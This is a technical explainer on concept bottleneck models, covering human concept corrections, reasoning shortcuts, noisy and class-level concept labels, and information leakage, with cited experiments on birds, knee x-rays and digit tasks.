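In the knee example, the ordinary loss on the grades is zero whether or not the units are swapped. The intervention loss measures the error after the true a is written into the "spur" unit and the true b into the "narrowing" unit. This average squared error is 0.5 for the swapped model and 0 for the unswapped one. Training with the intervention loss therefore favours the model whose units match their names.

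Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that the encoder follows because neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions. Since f already has to treat the "black wing" neuron as black wings in the second pass, the simplest way to do well in the first is for the encoder to use that neuron for black wings too. The ROC-AUC of 80.79% supports this hypothesis only indirectly.

The two losses don't guarantee this outcome. In a variation on the knee example, suppose f has the right weights, ŷ = 2 × (spur unit) + (narrowing unit), and the encoder is correct whenever the two findings agree. For a knee with narrowing only, the encoder outputs 0.5 for spur and 0 for narrowing, and for a knee with a spur only, it outputs 0.5 and 1. The grades are right in every case, and they remain right when someone sets both units to their true values, so both losses are zero. But correcting either concept alone produces a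 mean squared error of 0.5. If a person corrects every concept, only f has to use the values in the human sense, but if she corrects only some, the encoder's remaining outputs must also have their human meaning.

Espinosa Zarlenga reports similar trends on four further tasks, with one exception. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of its 85 attributes kept, jointly trained CBMs with the intervention loss were more accurate than independently trained CBMs before any correction, but their accuracy dropped as concepts were corrected. Their units had carried extra information about the animal, which the corrections overwrote. In another of the tasks, the concept labels came from pretrained models. An f trained on such labels learns each concept as those models label it, which helps a human corrector only as far as she would label it the same way.

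### Why alignment is necessary but not sufficient

The model's concept doesn't have to match the human one completely. Marconato and colleagues point out that people communicate well enough without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and that alignment only has to cover what the two sides exchange. A model that judges whether apples are ripe needs a unit that matches "red", but it doesn't matter how that unit responds to blue objects. For corrections, the match has to hold for the values a person is likely to enter, on the kinds of input the model will receive, and the less it holds there, the more a correction's success depends on luck.

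Correcting a concept output doesn't change the answer if f doesn't use that output, even if the output matches its human label perfectly. In networks that predict the concepts and the answer side by side, the answer uses none of the concept outputs, so a person can't correct it through them. These networks still had the lowest error on bird species of any model that Koh and colleagues tested, at 16.2%.

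Models that use their concept units only a little have a milder form of the problem. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a CBM on the 22 bird attributes plus 500 unlabelled units, and corrections helped it little. For each species, only about two of its five units with the largest weights were also in the top five of an independently trained CBM. Adding the intervention loss made corrections work well and raised the overlap to 4.3, close to the 4.45 between two independently trained CBMs that differed only in their random starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that no property of the concept representations is enough to make a model correctable, because the label predictor also matters.

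The form of f also matters. The knee models gained less from the same corrections when f was linear. A correction can also do damage even when a model's units match their names. When Shi and colleagues raised the right units on CUB, their edits fixed 61% of the wrong predictions but also changed about 10% of the correct ones. Stronger edits changed substantially more of the correct predictions.

Some concepts also influence one another. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a heated piece of metal, whose colour depends on its temperature. A model could have one unit for temperature and another for colour, both perfectly aligned, with no connection between them. Someone who raises the temperature value would expect the colour value to change as well, but it stays the same, and f receives a combination that no real piece of metal would show.

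## Why concepts need human labels, and where those labels fall short

Training a CBM on the answers alone would avoid the expense of labelling concepts, but its encoder can then learn the wrong concepts while the model still gets every answer right. This can happen even if the designer already knows the rule that leads from the concepts to the answer and builds it into the label predictor f.

### Every answer right, every concept wrong

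Suppose each image shows two handwritten bits, a and b. The answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same, a rule that logicians call exclusive or: y = a XOR b. The designer builds this rule into f, so only the encoder g has to learn. Suppose g learns to output the opposite of each bit. Flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ, so f still gives the right answer:

(1 − a) XOR (1 − b) = a XOR b

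| True bits a, b | True answer | Encoder's output | Answer with no correction | Answer with a corrected | Answer with both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This model has a task accuracy of 100% and a concept accuracy of 0%. Correcting one bit makes every answer wrong, and correcting both makes every answer right again. More training images wouldn't help, because the flipped encoder makes no errors that a loss on the answers could penalise.

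In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) use this flip as an example of a reasoning shortcut, a solution that reaches the right answers through concepts that don't mean what their names suggest. The term comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. They also describe a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". The car can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop every time. If engineers then reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians.

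Some rules give each combination of findings its own grade. In the knee example, the rule that severity is 2a + b does this for all four grades. If the designer fixes f to that rule, an encoder that gets every grade right must also get every finding right. The two units could swap only because f was learned too, so its weights could swap with them.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out how many shortcuts a task allows. They assume that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. An encoder that makes no random choices then amounts to a map α, which takes the true concept list c to the list α(c) that the encoder outputs. It fits the training answers perfectly if

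f(α(c)) = f(c) for every combination c in the training data

The correct map, α(c) = c, satisfies this, and every other map that does is a shortcut. With two-bit XOR, α can send each of the four combinations either to itself or to its opposite, so there are 2⁴ = 16 maps, 15 of them shortcuts. If the answer is the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd), α can send each of the eight combinations to any of the four with the same parity, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 maps.

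Trained networks do learn these shortcuts. For the three-bit task, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues gave their networks the bits themselves as input, so a network only had to copy them, and the training data included all eight combinations. They collected 30 well-fitted networks for each of three methods of building the rule into the model, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of the networks had learned one, depending on the method.

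The shortcuts disappeared in both tasks when each concept could depend only on its own bit or digit. A designer can arrange this by applying one shared network to each digit separately. But sharing a network doesn't remove the shortcut in the two-bit example, where a network that flips every bit still gets every answer right. It also requires an input that comes in separate pieces, and the findings in a knee x-ray aren't separated this way.

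In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura and colleagues (2026) trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rule, such as the equal treatment of pedestrians and red lights. They propose a procedure for checking, before training, whether a set of constraints allows only the intended concepts.

An ordinary CBM also has to learn f, which leaves much more room for error. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if f is fixed and about 100,000 if f is learned. The larger number excludes solutions that only reorder the concepts or consistently relabel their values, as the flipped bits do. These solutions would still mislead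 anyone correcting a CBM with named units.

Bortolotti and colleagues then trained a CBM on the odd-or-even task without concept labels. It scored 0.90 out of 1 on the answers and 0.09 on the digits (both F1 scores), even after they matched its units to the digits as favourably as possible. On pictures of simple objects, the same kind of model scored 0.99 on the answers and 0.19 on the concepts. But when trained to predict the sum itself, it scored 0.98 on the answers and 0.99 on the digits. A model has to tell all the digits apart to predict the sum, but it only has to classify each digit as odd or even to predict the sum's parity, and the models tended to learn the simpler concepts.

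A designer without concept labels can still look for signs that a model has learned shortcuts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues suggest training several models to high task accuracy and comparing their concept predictions. If the models disagree, at least some have learned shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that they haven't, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### How far a few concept labels go

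Labelling some concepts rules out some shortcuts. In the two-bit example, labelling the images of one combination, such as 0, 0, halves the number of possible maps from 16 to 8. Labelling three of the four combinations still leaves one shortcut. But labelling only bit a, in images of all four combinations, leaves none, because an encoder that gets a right must also get b right to produce the right answer. If one shared network reads both bits, a single labelled image rules out the flip. How much labels help therefore depends on the task, the architecture and which concepts people label, as well as on the number of labels.

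Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, people would have to label every possible combination of concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. A flexible enough encoder could fit the labels on the combinations in its training data and still get the others wrong.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested partial labels on a digit-addition task with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in the training data. In each pair, both digits were even or both were odd, which let the networks swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. With partial concept labels alone, the three methods scored 0.1%, 21.5% and 0.2% on the digits. The scores rose to 88.0%, 41.5% and 98.6% when the researchers also rewarded the encoder for spreading its predictions across all the digits.

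Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used labels differently and got much better results on the same kind of task. They gave the model one labelled example of each concept and had it classify new inputs by their similarity to these examples. This raised the concept score from 4% to 96% on one task and from 25% to 94% on a second, logical task. The method assumes that inputs with the same concept lie close together in the network's internal space, which is easier to achieve with handwritten digits than with street scenes.

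Training on a second task can also replace some labels. When Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained networks only to add digits, the concept score was about zero. When the networks had to predict both the sum and the product, the score was above 98% for all three methods. But few real problems come with a second task like this.

Labels helped less on a dataset of real driving photographs, where the model uses 21 concepts, such as "road clear", to predict which actions are allowed. Concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered the action score from 71.4% to 68.2%. Part of the problem was that in many scenes where the car could turn left, annotators had marked the concepts needed to predict this as absent.

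Concept labels train only the encoder, even when every concept is labelled. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on the odd-or-even task without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. With every digit labelled, it scored 0.97 on the kinds of pairs it had seen in training but only 0.40 on the new ones. The label predictor can learn a rule that happens to work on the training pairs, such as subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, which gives −1 instead of 1 on the new pairs. The score on those pairs rose to 0.97 when the researchers also trained the label predictor directly on true digit values and their answers.

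### What labels cost

Skirzyński and colleagues write that a task with m concepts costs m times as much to annotate. Labelling every photograph in CUB with every attribute takes about 3.7 million labels. Online workers could supply those labels, but medical concepts need people who can recognise them. Of the ten datasets that CBM researchers use most, the three on skin lesions have 3,230, 2,022 and 200 images.

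Skirzyński and colleagues also found problems in these ten datasets. Eight have subjective concepts, six have labels with errors or uncertainty, and five have missing values. CUB has all three problems. The researchers couldn't check the OAI labels for errors.

Developers can save money by having pretrained models produce the labels, or by giving every image in a class the labels that describe the class as a whole.

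### A label for the species, not the photograph

The majority vote that Koh and colleagues applied to CUB removes much of the disagreement between workers. But it also labels a bird photographed from behind as having a striped chest if most birds of its species have one. The unit called "striped chest" therefore learns from labels that mean "belongs to a species that usually has a striped chest".

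An encoder can match such labels either by detecting stripes on the chest or by recognising the species from anything in the picture and outputting that species' attributes. The concept loss L_C doesn't distinguish between the two methods, and neither does concept accuracy, because the test photographs have the same kind of labels. The second method has an advantage when the chest is out of view. The OAI labels don't have this problem, because radiologists graded each x-ray separately, and two knees with the same overall grade can have different findings.

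Class-level labels also limit which combinations of concepts appear in training. CUB has 200 species, so it has at most 200 different concept lists, out of about 5 × 10³³ that 112 yes-or-no attributes could form. Most of those would describe impossible birds, but no training example is labelled with every attribute of its species except one. A person who corrects a single concept often produces such a list.

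Ordinary training methods can also leave an image with a label that no longer matches it. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, note that engineers commonly crop and shift training images at random to make a network more robust. A crop may cut off a bird's belly, but the label "white underparts" stays. In one example, they covered the white underparts of a bird in a photograph. A CBM trained in the usual way then gave white underparts a probability of 0.01, as though the photograph showed a belly of another colour. A model trained with their new loss gave 0.53, which better reflects that the belly was hidden.

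### What wrong labels do to corrections

Some labels are wrong. Penaloza and colleagues cite an estimate that 12% of the animal images in ImageNet's validation set are mislabelled, and they expect concept labels to be worse because each image needs so many of them.

When a concept is rare, even a modest error rate makes many of its "yes" labels wrong. Suppose an attribute is present in one photograph in ten, as is typical of CUB, and annotators give the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. Out of 1,000 photographs, 100 have the attribute, and 90 of these get a correct "yes". Of the 900 without it, another 90 get a mistaken "yes". Half of the 180 "yes" labels are therefore wrong, even though 90% of all the labels are right.

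A label predictor f trained on such labels would learn to give a "yes" little weight, because it is weak evidence. If a careful person later enters a correct "yes", f would give it the same small weight, so the correction would change the answer less than it should.

Penaloza and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping 10% to 40% of the training labels in three image datasets. For ordinary CBMs, task accuracy and concept detection dropped significantly, by up to about 25%, except on a dataset of animal photographs. The noise also made corrections significantly less effective. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used the same kind of random flips on CUB and the animal photographs, and found that task accuracy, concept accuracy and a measure of concept alignment all declined.

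Real annotators don't make mistakes at random, so Penaloza and colleagues also ran a test that flipped more of the labels they were less sure of. The CUB workers had rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 4, and the test flipped 10% of the most confident labels, 20% of the next group and so on. Accuracy at predicting species fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%. The concept predictions were damaged more, with their average ROC-AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, falling from 0.937 to 0.876.

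The new loss limits this damage. During training, it draws a value for each concept from the model's own predicted probabilities and updates the model only when that value differs from the label. In the confidence test, the model trained with this loss had an accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 80.0% without the added errors. Correcting its concepts also kept working until the error rate reached around 40%.

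Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb the updates less under this loss than under the usual one. But the proof relies on the new loss making smaller updates for all labels, right or wrong, so the experiments are better evidence for the method.

Researchers mostly don't know how many labels in existing datasets are wrong, so it is hard to tell whether poor results come from the model or the labels. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built artificial tasks in which they know every true concept value and can add errors in controlled amounts.

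### Distinctions the vocabulary lacks

Accurate labels can't help with a distinction that nobody labelled. In one of the artificial tasks, a model sorts drawings of robots into two fictional types, and the type depends partly on whether the feet are pointy or flat. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined annotators who never name that distinction and instead list the six specific foot shapes in their sample. At test time, 40% of the robots have one of four new foot shapes. For those robots, the correct value of every foot concept is "no", so f has no information about whether the feet are pointy.

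With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, against 92% of the others. When the concept list contained "pointy or flat" instead, the figures were 91% and 93%. The annotators in this example made no labelling errors, but they described the feet at the wrong level of detail.

A missing concept can also make the named concepts relate to each other unexpectedly. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but a traveller who goes down towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both poles at once. She can't make sense of this observation because she has no concept of depth.

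The name comes from physics, where a group of magnetic spins is frustrated if no arrangement can satisfy all the forces between them. To find such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare two named concepts, 1 and 2, with an unnamed feature d that they extract from a network's internal activations. If s is the similarity between two of these, which can be positive or negative, the three are frustrated when

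sign(s₁₂) ≠ sign(s₁d × s₂d)

In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so s₁₂ is negative. Depth opposes both of them, so the product on the right is positive, and the signs differ. Intuitively, two distances that both oppose depth should go together.

When measuring similarity, Parisini and colleagues weight each direction in the network's internal space by how strongly it affects the predicted answer. Their simulated task was to predict whether a treasure lies within a certain distance. They ran it 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one, where depth has no effect on the distances to the poles. The average frustration score was significantly higher on the round Earth (p = 0.005). With ordinary, unweighted similarity, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.12). They also report that they detected frustration in language and vision models, and that adding the missing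 concept changed how the model represented the others.

A frustrated triple is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the vocabulary is wrong, because three quantities can all be negatively related without contradiction. The method also finds a direction in the network's internal space rather than a word, so a person still has to work out that the direction means "depth" and label it.

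### The right answer from the wrong evidence

A concept label gives the right value for an image but doesn't show which part of the image makes it right. Suppose a radiologist marks a bone spur as present. An encoder can match her label by detecting the spur or by detecting something that usually accompanies spurs. If the two nearly always occur together in the training data, the concept loss will be almost the same either way.

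In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined which parts of an image CBMs use to predict concepts on CUB. They made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Their main method gradually turns a baseline image, such as random noise, into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the concept prediction over the steps. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird instead of the wing. For "leg colour", none of the three methods they tried highlighted the leg. They used training photographs for which the models predicted the concepts correctly, so wrong predictions don't explain these results.

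The result was the same for joint and independent models. An independently trained encoder learns only from concept labels, so the species task can't be the whole explanation. CUB's class-level labels are a plausible cause, because the species determines each label and the whole bird is good evidence of its species. But Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods aren't well suited to concept bottlenecks, so the maps may be misleading.

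Changing the image is a more direct test. If part of the picture is irrelevant to wing colour, altering it should leave the wing-colour units unchanged. Koh and colleagues came close to this test when they pasted birds onto misleading backgrounds. Their CBMs misidentified about twice as many birds on those backgrounds as in the ordinary photographs. Since f received only the concepts, any effect of the background on the answer must have passed through the concept units. The comparison is rough because the models tested on misleading backgrounds had also trained on pasted backgrounds.

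In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) changed the architecture so that people can see what the model treats as an example of each concept. Their model cuts the image into parts, such as the separate objects in a scene. It compares each part with a set of learned example images, called prototypes, and picks the most similar one. Each prototype has its own list of concepts, which the model assigns to the matching part. The label predictor then computes the answer from the concept values, which are rounded to 0 or 1.

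A person can read the prototypes as a table with a picture in one column and its concepts in the other. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then for this model "red" means "looks like the first picture or the second". Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar image part from the training data, so that people see a realistic picture. It also recomputes each prototype's internal representation from its picture, so the prototype can't store anything the picture doesn't show.

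Corrections to the table also last, because relabelling a prototype affects every later image that matches it, while changing a concept in an ordinary CBM affects only one image. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this on pairs of coloured handwritten digits after training with deliberately wrong concept labels. As a result, some prototypes showed one digit but were labelled as another. Correcting their labels raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting them instead raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%.

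The prototype model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary CBM in the same experiments. On CUB, its species accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary CBM. On photographs of celebrities' faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3%. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives people a longer table to check.

The prototypes only partly show what evidence the model uses. When the model cuts an image into parts, it masks everything outside each part, so the rest of the image can't influence that part's concepts. But on CUB, Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as a single part. A prototype for "striped chest" is therefore a picture of an entire bird, and a person can't tell whether the model matched the stripes or the species. Even with smaller parts, a neural network still computes how similar pictures are, and the table doesn't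 show which features it compares.

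## How accurate concepts can still carry hidden information

An encoder can predict every concept correctly and still pass extra information to the label predictor f. For example, the human label for a bone spur is yes or no, but the unit that predicts it outputs a number. f can learn to treat 0.63 differently from 0.90, even though both mean "yes". Information beyond what the human label contains is called leakage. It matters for corrections because a person who overwrites the number with a plain yes or no deletes that information.

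### A unit that is always right and still leaks

Suppose a knee's severity is y = 2a + u. Here a is 1 if there is a bone spur, and u is 1 if there is a second finding that nobody labelled. Each finding is present in half of all knees, independently of the other. An invented CBM has a single concept unit, named "spur", and its encoder outputs

s = 0.1 + (0.8/3) × y

The label predictor reverses this formula:

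ŷ = 3.75 × (s − 0.1)

| Spur a, unlabelled u | True grade | Unit's output s | s rounded | Grade with no correction | Grade with s set to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 | −0.375 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0.63 | 1 | 2 | 3.375 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 3 | 3.375 |
| Mean squared error | | | | 0 | 1.02 |

Both the concept accuracy and the task accuracy are 100%, and neither figure reveals that the unit also contains u.

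Now a radiologist checks the x-ray, confirms the model's prediction about the spur and enters a 0 or a 1. The mean squared error rises from 0 to about 1.02. The best prediction based only on whether there is a spur is 2a + 0.5, halfway between the two possible grades, and its error is 0.25. Confirming a correct concept has therefore left the model with about four times the error of one that never had any hidden information.

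Most of this damage comes from the number she enters. The unit's average output is about 0.23 for knees without a spur and 0.77 for knees with one. If she entered those values, f would return 0.5 or 2.5, and the error would be 0.25. Under Koh and colleagues' percentile rule, she would enter 0.1 and 0.9, and the error would be 0.5. But no choice of numbers gets the error below 0.25, because any correction erases u.

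Joint training can favour a model like this one. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is the negative logarithm of the probability the encoder gives to the correct value. This loss averages 0.28 for this encoder and 0 for one that outputs exactly a, but the second encoder leaves an error of 0.25 in the grade, so the leaky model has the lower total loss when the concept weight λ is below about 0.89. A non-linear f can use much smaller differences in the encoder's output. If the encoder outputs 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 for the four kinds of knee, its concept loss is only 0.015, and λ would have to exceed about 16 to remove the leaky model's advantage.

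With several units, information can also be hidden in their relative values. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of cats and dogs, which all have fur and a tail. An encoder could make "fur" slightly more probable than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. Both concepts would be correct for every animal, and f could still use the difference to predict the species. If someone then set "fur" to 1, comparing the two values would no longer indicate the species.

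### Leakage in bits

Information theory makes the idea precise. The entropy H(v) is the uncertainty about a quantity v, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that goes away when someone learns another quantity w:

I(v; w) = H(v) − H(v | w)

Anything after the vertical bar is already known. With c for the true concepts and ĉ for the encoder's outputs, two kinds of leakage are

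task leakage = I(ĉ; y | c)

inter-concept leakage from unit i about concept j = I(ĉ_i; c_j | c_i)

Task leakage is how much someone who already knows every true concept can learn about the answer from the units. In the knee example, a person who knows a still has one bit of uncertainty about u. Seeing s removes all of it, so the task leakage is one bit.

Inter-concept leakage is information that one concept's unit carries about a different concept. Suppose radiologists had labelled narrowing too, and the "spur" unit output 0.8 for a spur alone and 0.9 for a spur with narrowing. Both units would then carry information about narrowing, but a radiologist who corrected the "narrowing" unit would leave the "spur" unit unchanged. If f had learned to use both, it would receive contradictory information about narrowing.

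If the concept list is complete, task leakage must be zero, because the input contains no further information about the answer. This can make the measure misleading on CUB, where the species-level labels leave little more to learn about the answer. Measured leakage can therefore be low even if the encoder recognises the species and encodes it in its outputs.

### How leakage came to light

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a CBM to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, with "is a 4" and "is a 5" as its only concepts. The training and test data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A model that used only those yes-or-no values would be right half the time, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

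The experiment used sequential training, in which the encoder never sees the odd/even labels, so joint training can't explain this result. An encoder's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so different digits that aren't 4 get slightly different probabilities. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images vary most, and that direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. Sequential training doesn't train the encoder to leak label information, but the label predictor f can still learn to use any differences in the encoder's outputs.

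Leakage can happen even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues defined random concepts by cutting the space of possible images in two at arbitrary places. With 100 such concepts, a model that used the predicted probabilities got 92.4% of the digits right, compared with 78.3% for one that used the yes-or-no values. They took the second figure as a sign that even yes-or-no concepts can carry unintended information. But the labels themselves contain that information, so it isn't leakage in the sense defined above. The 14-point gap is better evidence of leakage.

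A CBM's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts matter to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement data. The model's predicted probability of "increased tremors" might predict the disease very well even if the tremors themselves did not.

Another experiment tested what happens when a concept is missing. Each example had three hidden numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The concepts were the signs of the three numbers, but the model had units and labels for only two of them. Those two signs determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. When they differ, the answer depends on the missing sign, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the two signs alone allow at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained CBM exceeded 90%. Its ROC-AUC was 0.999, against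 0.875 for a network given the true values of the two signs. Each of the CBM's two units predicted the missing sign with a ROC-AUC of about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5.

A third, unlabelled unit added to hold the missing sign didn't reliably learn it, and the two labelled units still leaked information about it, with ROC-AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Even when all three signs were labelled, each unit predicted the other two signs with ROC-AUCs of about 0.65.

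Another attempted fix, concept whitening, forces the units to be uncorrelated, but correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If a variable t is equally likely to be positive or negative, t and t² can be uncorrelated even though t determines t² exactly. In a whitened network trained on digits, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts from any of the network's units.

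Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in CBMs trained on knee x-rays. They trained CBMs with only one of the ten concepts and compared each with a predictor that was given the radiologists' true value for that concept. The joint CBMs had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, while the predictors had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. For one concept, the joint CBM's error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the predictor and 0.42 for all ten units together. Because the joint CBMs did better than the true concept values allow, they must have been using information beyond the concepts themselves.

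This test can detect leakage but can't rule it out. With all ten concepts, the predictor that received the true values had an error of 0.16, far below the joint CBM's 0.42. The joint CBM could still have leakage, because errors in its predicted concepts could hide the benefit of the extra information.

### Measuring it in larger models

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving known properties of the images off the concept list and then trying to recover them from the trained units. For a left-out property n and the units' values z, they report

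leaked share = [H(n | c) − H(n | c, z)] / H(n)

They estimate the two terms in the brackets by training two classifiers to predict n, one from only the true concepts and the other from those concepts and the units. In the invented knee model, u is the left-out property. The first classifier would do no better than guessing, the second would always be right, and the leaked share would be 100%.

Some leakage is detail that the encoder never discarded. On MPI3D, a set of pictures of simple objects that vary in seven known ways, the leaked share was 28.1% for an ordinary CBM and 35.0% for a network trained without concepts, so the concept loss removed only about a fifth of the unwanted information. The ordinary CBM also carried 7.4% of the information about the object's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, a similar dataset, it carried 20.6% of the information about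 an irrelevant property.

A developer usually can't calculate this share because it requires labels for the property missing from the concept list. The oracle impurity score is a substitute that needs only the labelled concepts. It checks whether the units reveal more about one another's concepts than the true concepts do. On each of five datasets, Almudévar and colleagues found that the two measures ranked their models similarly, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90.

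Models that can store more information about each concept often leak more. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. Its leaked share on MPI3D was 43.2%, higher than that of the network with no concepts. On Shapes3D, however, it leaked slightly less than an ordinary CBM.

### Independent training

The easiest remedy is to train f on the true concept values. In the knee example, f would learn 2a + 0.5 from zeros and ones, and including u would not lower the encoder's loss. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three schemes that achieves the goals of CBMs.

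Independent training doesn't completely prevent hidden information from reaching f, because f still receives numbers between 0 and 1 when the model is in use. For several of the ten knee concepts, the independently trained model did slightly better with the encoder's output than with the radiologists' value (an error of 0.65 against 0.70 in one case). The encoder's intermediate values presumably carry information about overall severity that the recorded score leaves out. But f has never trained on those values, so it can't have learned a code for them.

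The independent model is less accurate than a joint one. On the bird data, Havasi and colleagues found that the independent model got the species right 72.8% of the time, compared with up to 82.7% for a joint model, a larger gap than Koh and colleagues had found.

### Yes-or-no concepts

Havasi and colleagues call a CBM soft if f receives probabilities and hard if it receives only zeros and ones. Their hard CBM samples a yes or no for each concept from the encoder's probabilities, runs f on the resulting list, and averages the outputs over 200 samples. Because f is trained on the true concepts and receives only zeros and ones, it can't learn to treat probabilities of 0.63 and 0.90 differently.

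A hard CBM loses whatever information the concept list leaves out, and also information about which concepts occur together. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. Sampling the two concepts independently gives both in a quarter of the draws and neither in another quarter. A soft f can learn that two probabilities of 0.5 mean one or the other, but a hard f receives only the sampled values, even when the combination is impossible.

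To avoid these impossible combinations, Havasi and colleagues made the encoder autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the concepts one after another and takes its earlier decisions into account:

p(c | x) = p(c_1 | x) × p(c_2 | x, c_1) × … × p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_(k−1))

Once it has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero.

The experiments used CUB and hospital records, where the task is to predict an early warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The measure of concept accuracy is unusually strict because it counts a case as correct only if every concept is right.

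| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: score right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

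The joint model in the third row predicts the species well but almost never gets all of a bird's attributes right. In this experiment, the sequential and joint models quickly got worse as concepts were corrected, and they still made mistakes when every concept had its true value. The independent and hard models improved with corrections, and the autoregressive model did best on both datasets. Koh and colleagues had found, however, that corrections helped a joint model that takes probabilities as input.

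The bird results make the hard models look somewhat better than they are. The independent soft model and the plain hard model both train their encoders only on concept labels, so leakage can't explain why the soft model gets 48.1% and the hard model 68.0%. A more likely reason is that the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. On the hospital records, both trained for 20 passes and their concept accuracy was identical. The hard bird models also used a small neural network as their label predictor, while the soft ones used a single linear layer. The autoregressive model's gain on the hospital records, from 38.7% to 41.0%, is cleaner evidence because these differences don't affect it.

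An autoregressive encoder also takes longer to train. One pass through the hospital records took 173 seconds instead of 27, and one through the birds took 83 seconds instead of 51. The correction procedure is more complicated too, because correcting a concept should affect the ones that the encoder predicted before it.

Hard concepts keep hidden information from reaching f but don't remove it from the encoder. Almudévar and colleagues found that the leaked share in the encoder's scores was 28.2% for an autoregressive model on MPI3D, almost the same as in an ordinary CBM. Corrections work properly in such a model, but a score that a person reads as the degree of "bone spur" still mixes that concept with other information.

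### Minimal concept bottleneck models

Almudévar and colleagues try to remove the extra information from the units themselves. The ordinary concept loss trains each unit to contain its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. Once a raw score is far enough above zero, the predicted probability of a "yes" is nearly 1 and the loss is close to zero. Scores of 6 and 9 therefore give almost the same loss, and the difference between them can encode something else.

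Their minimal CBM adds a penalty on exactly that freedom. Let z_j be the value of unit j, which during training is the encoder's output g_j(x) plus random noise. The unit is clean if, once the true concept c_j is known, the input reveals nothing more about z_j. The quantity to reduce is therefore

I(z_j; x | c_j) = E[ log ( p(z_j | x) / p(z_j | c_j) ) ]

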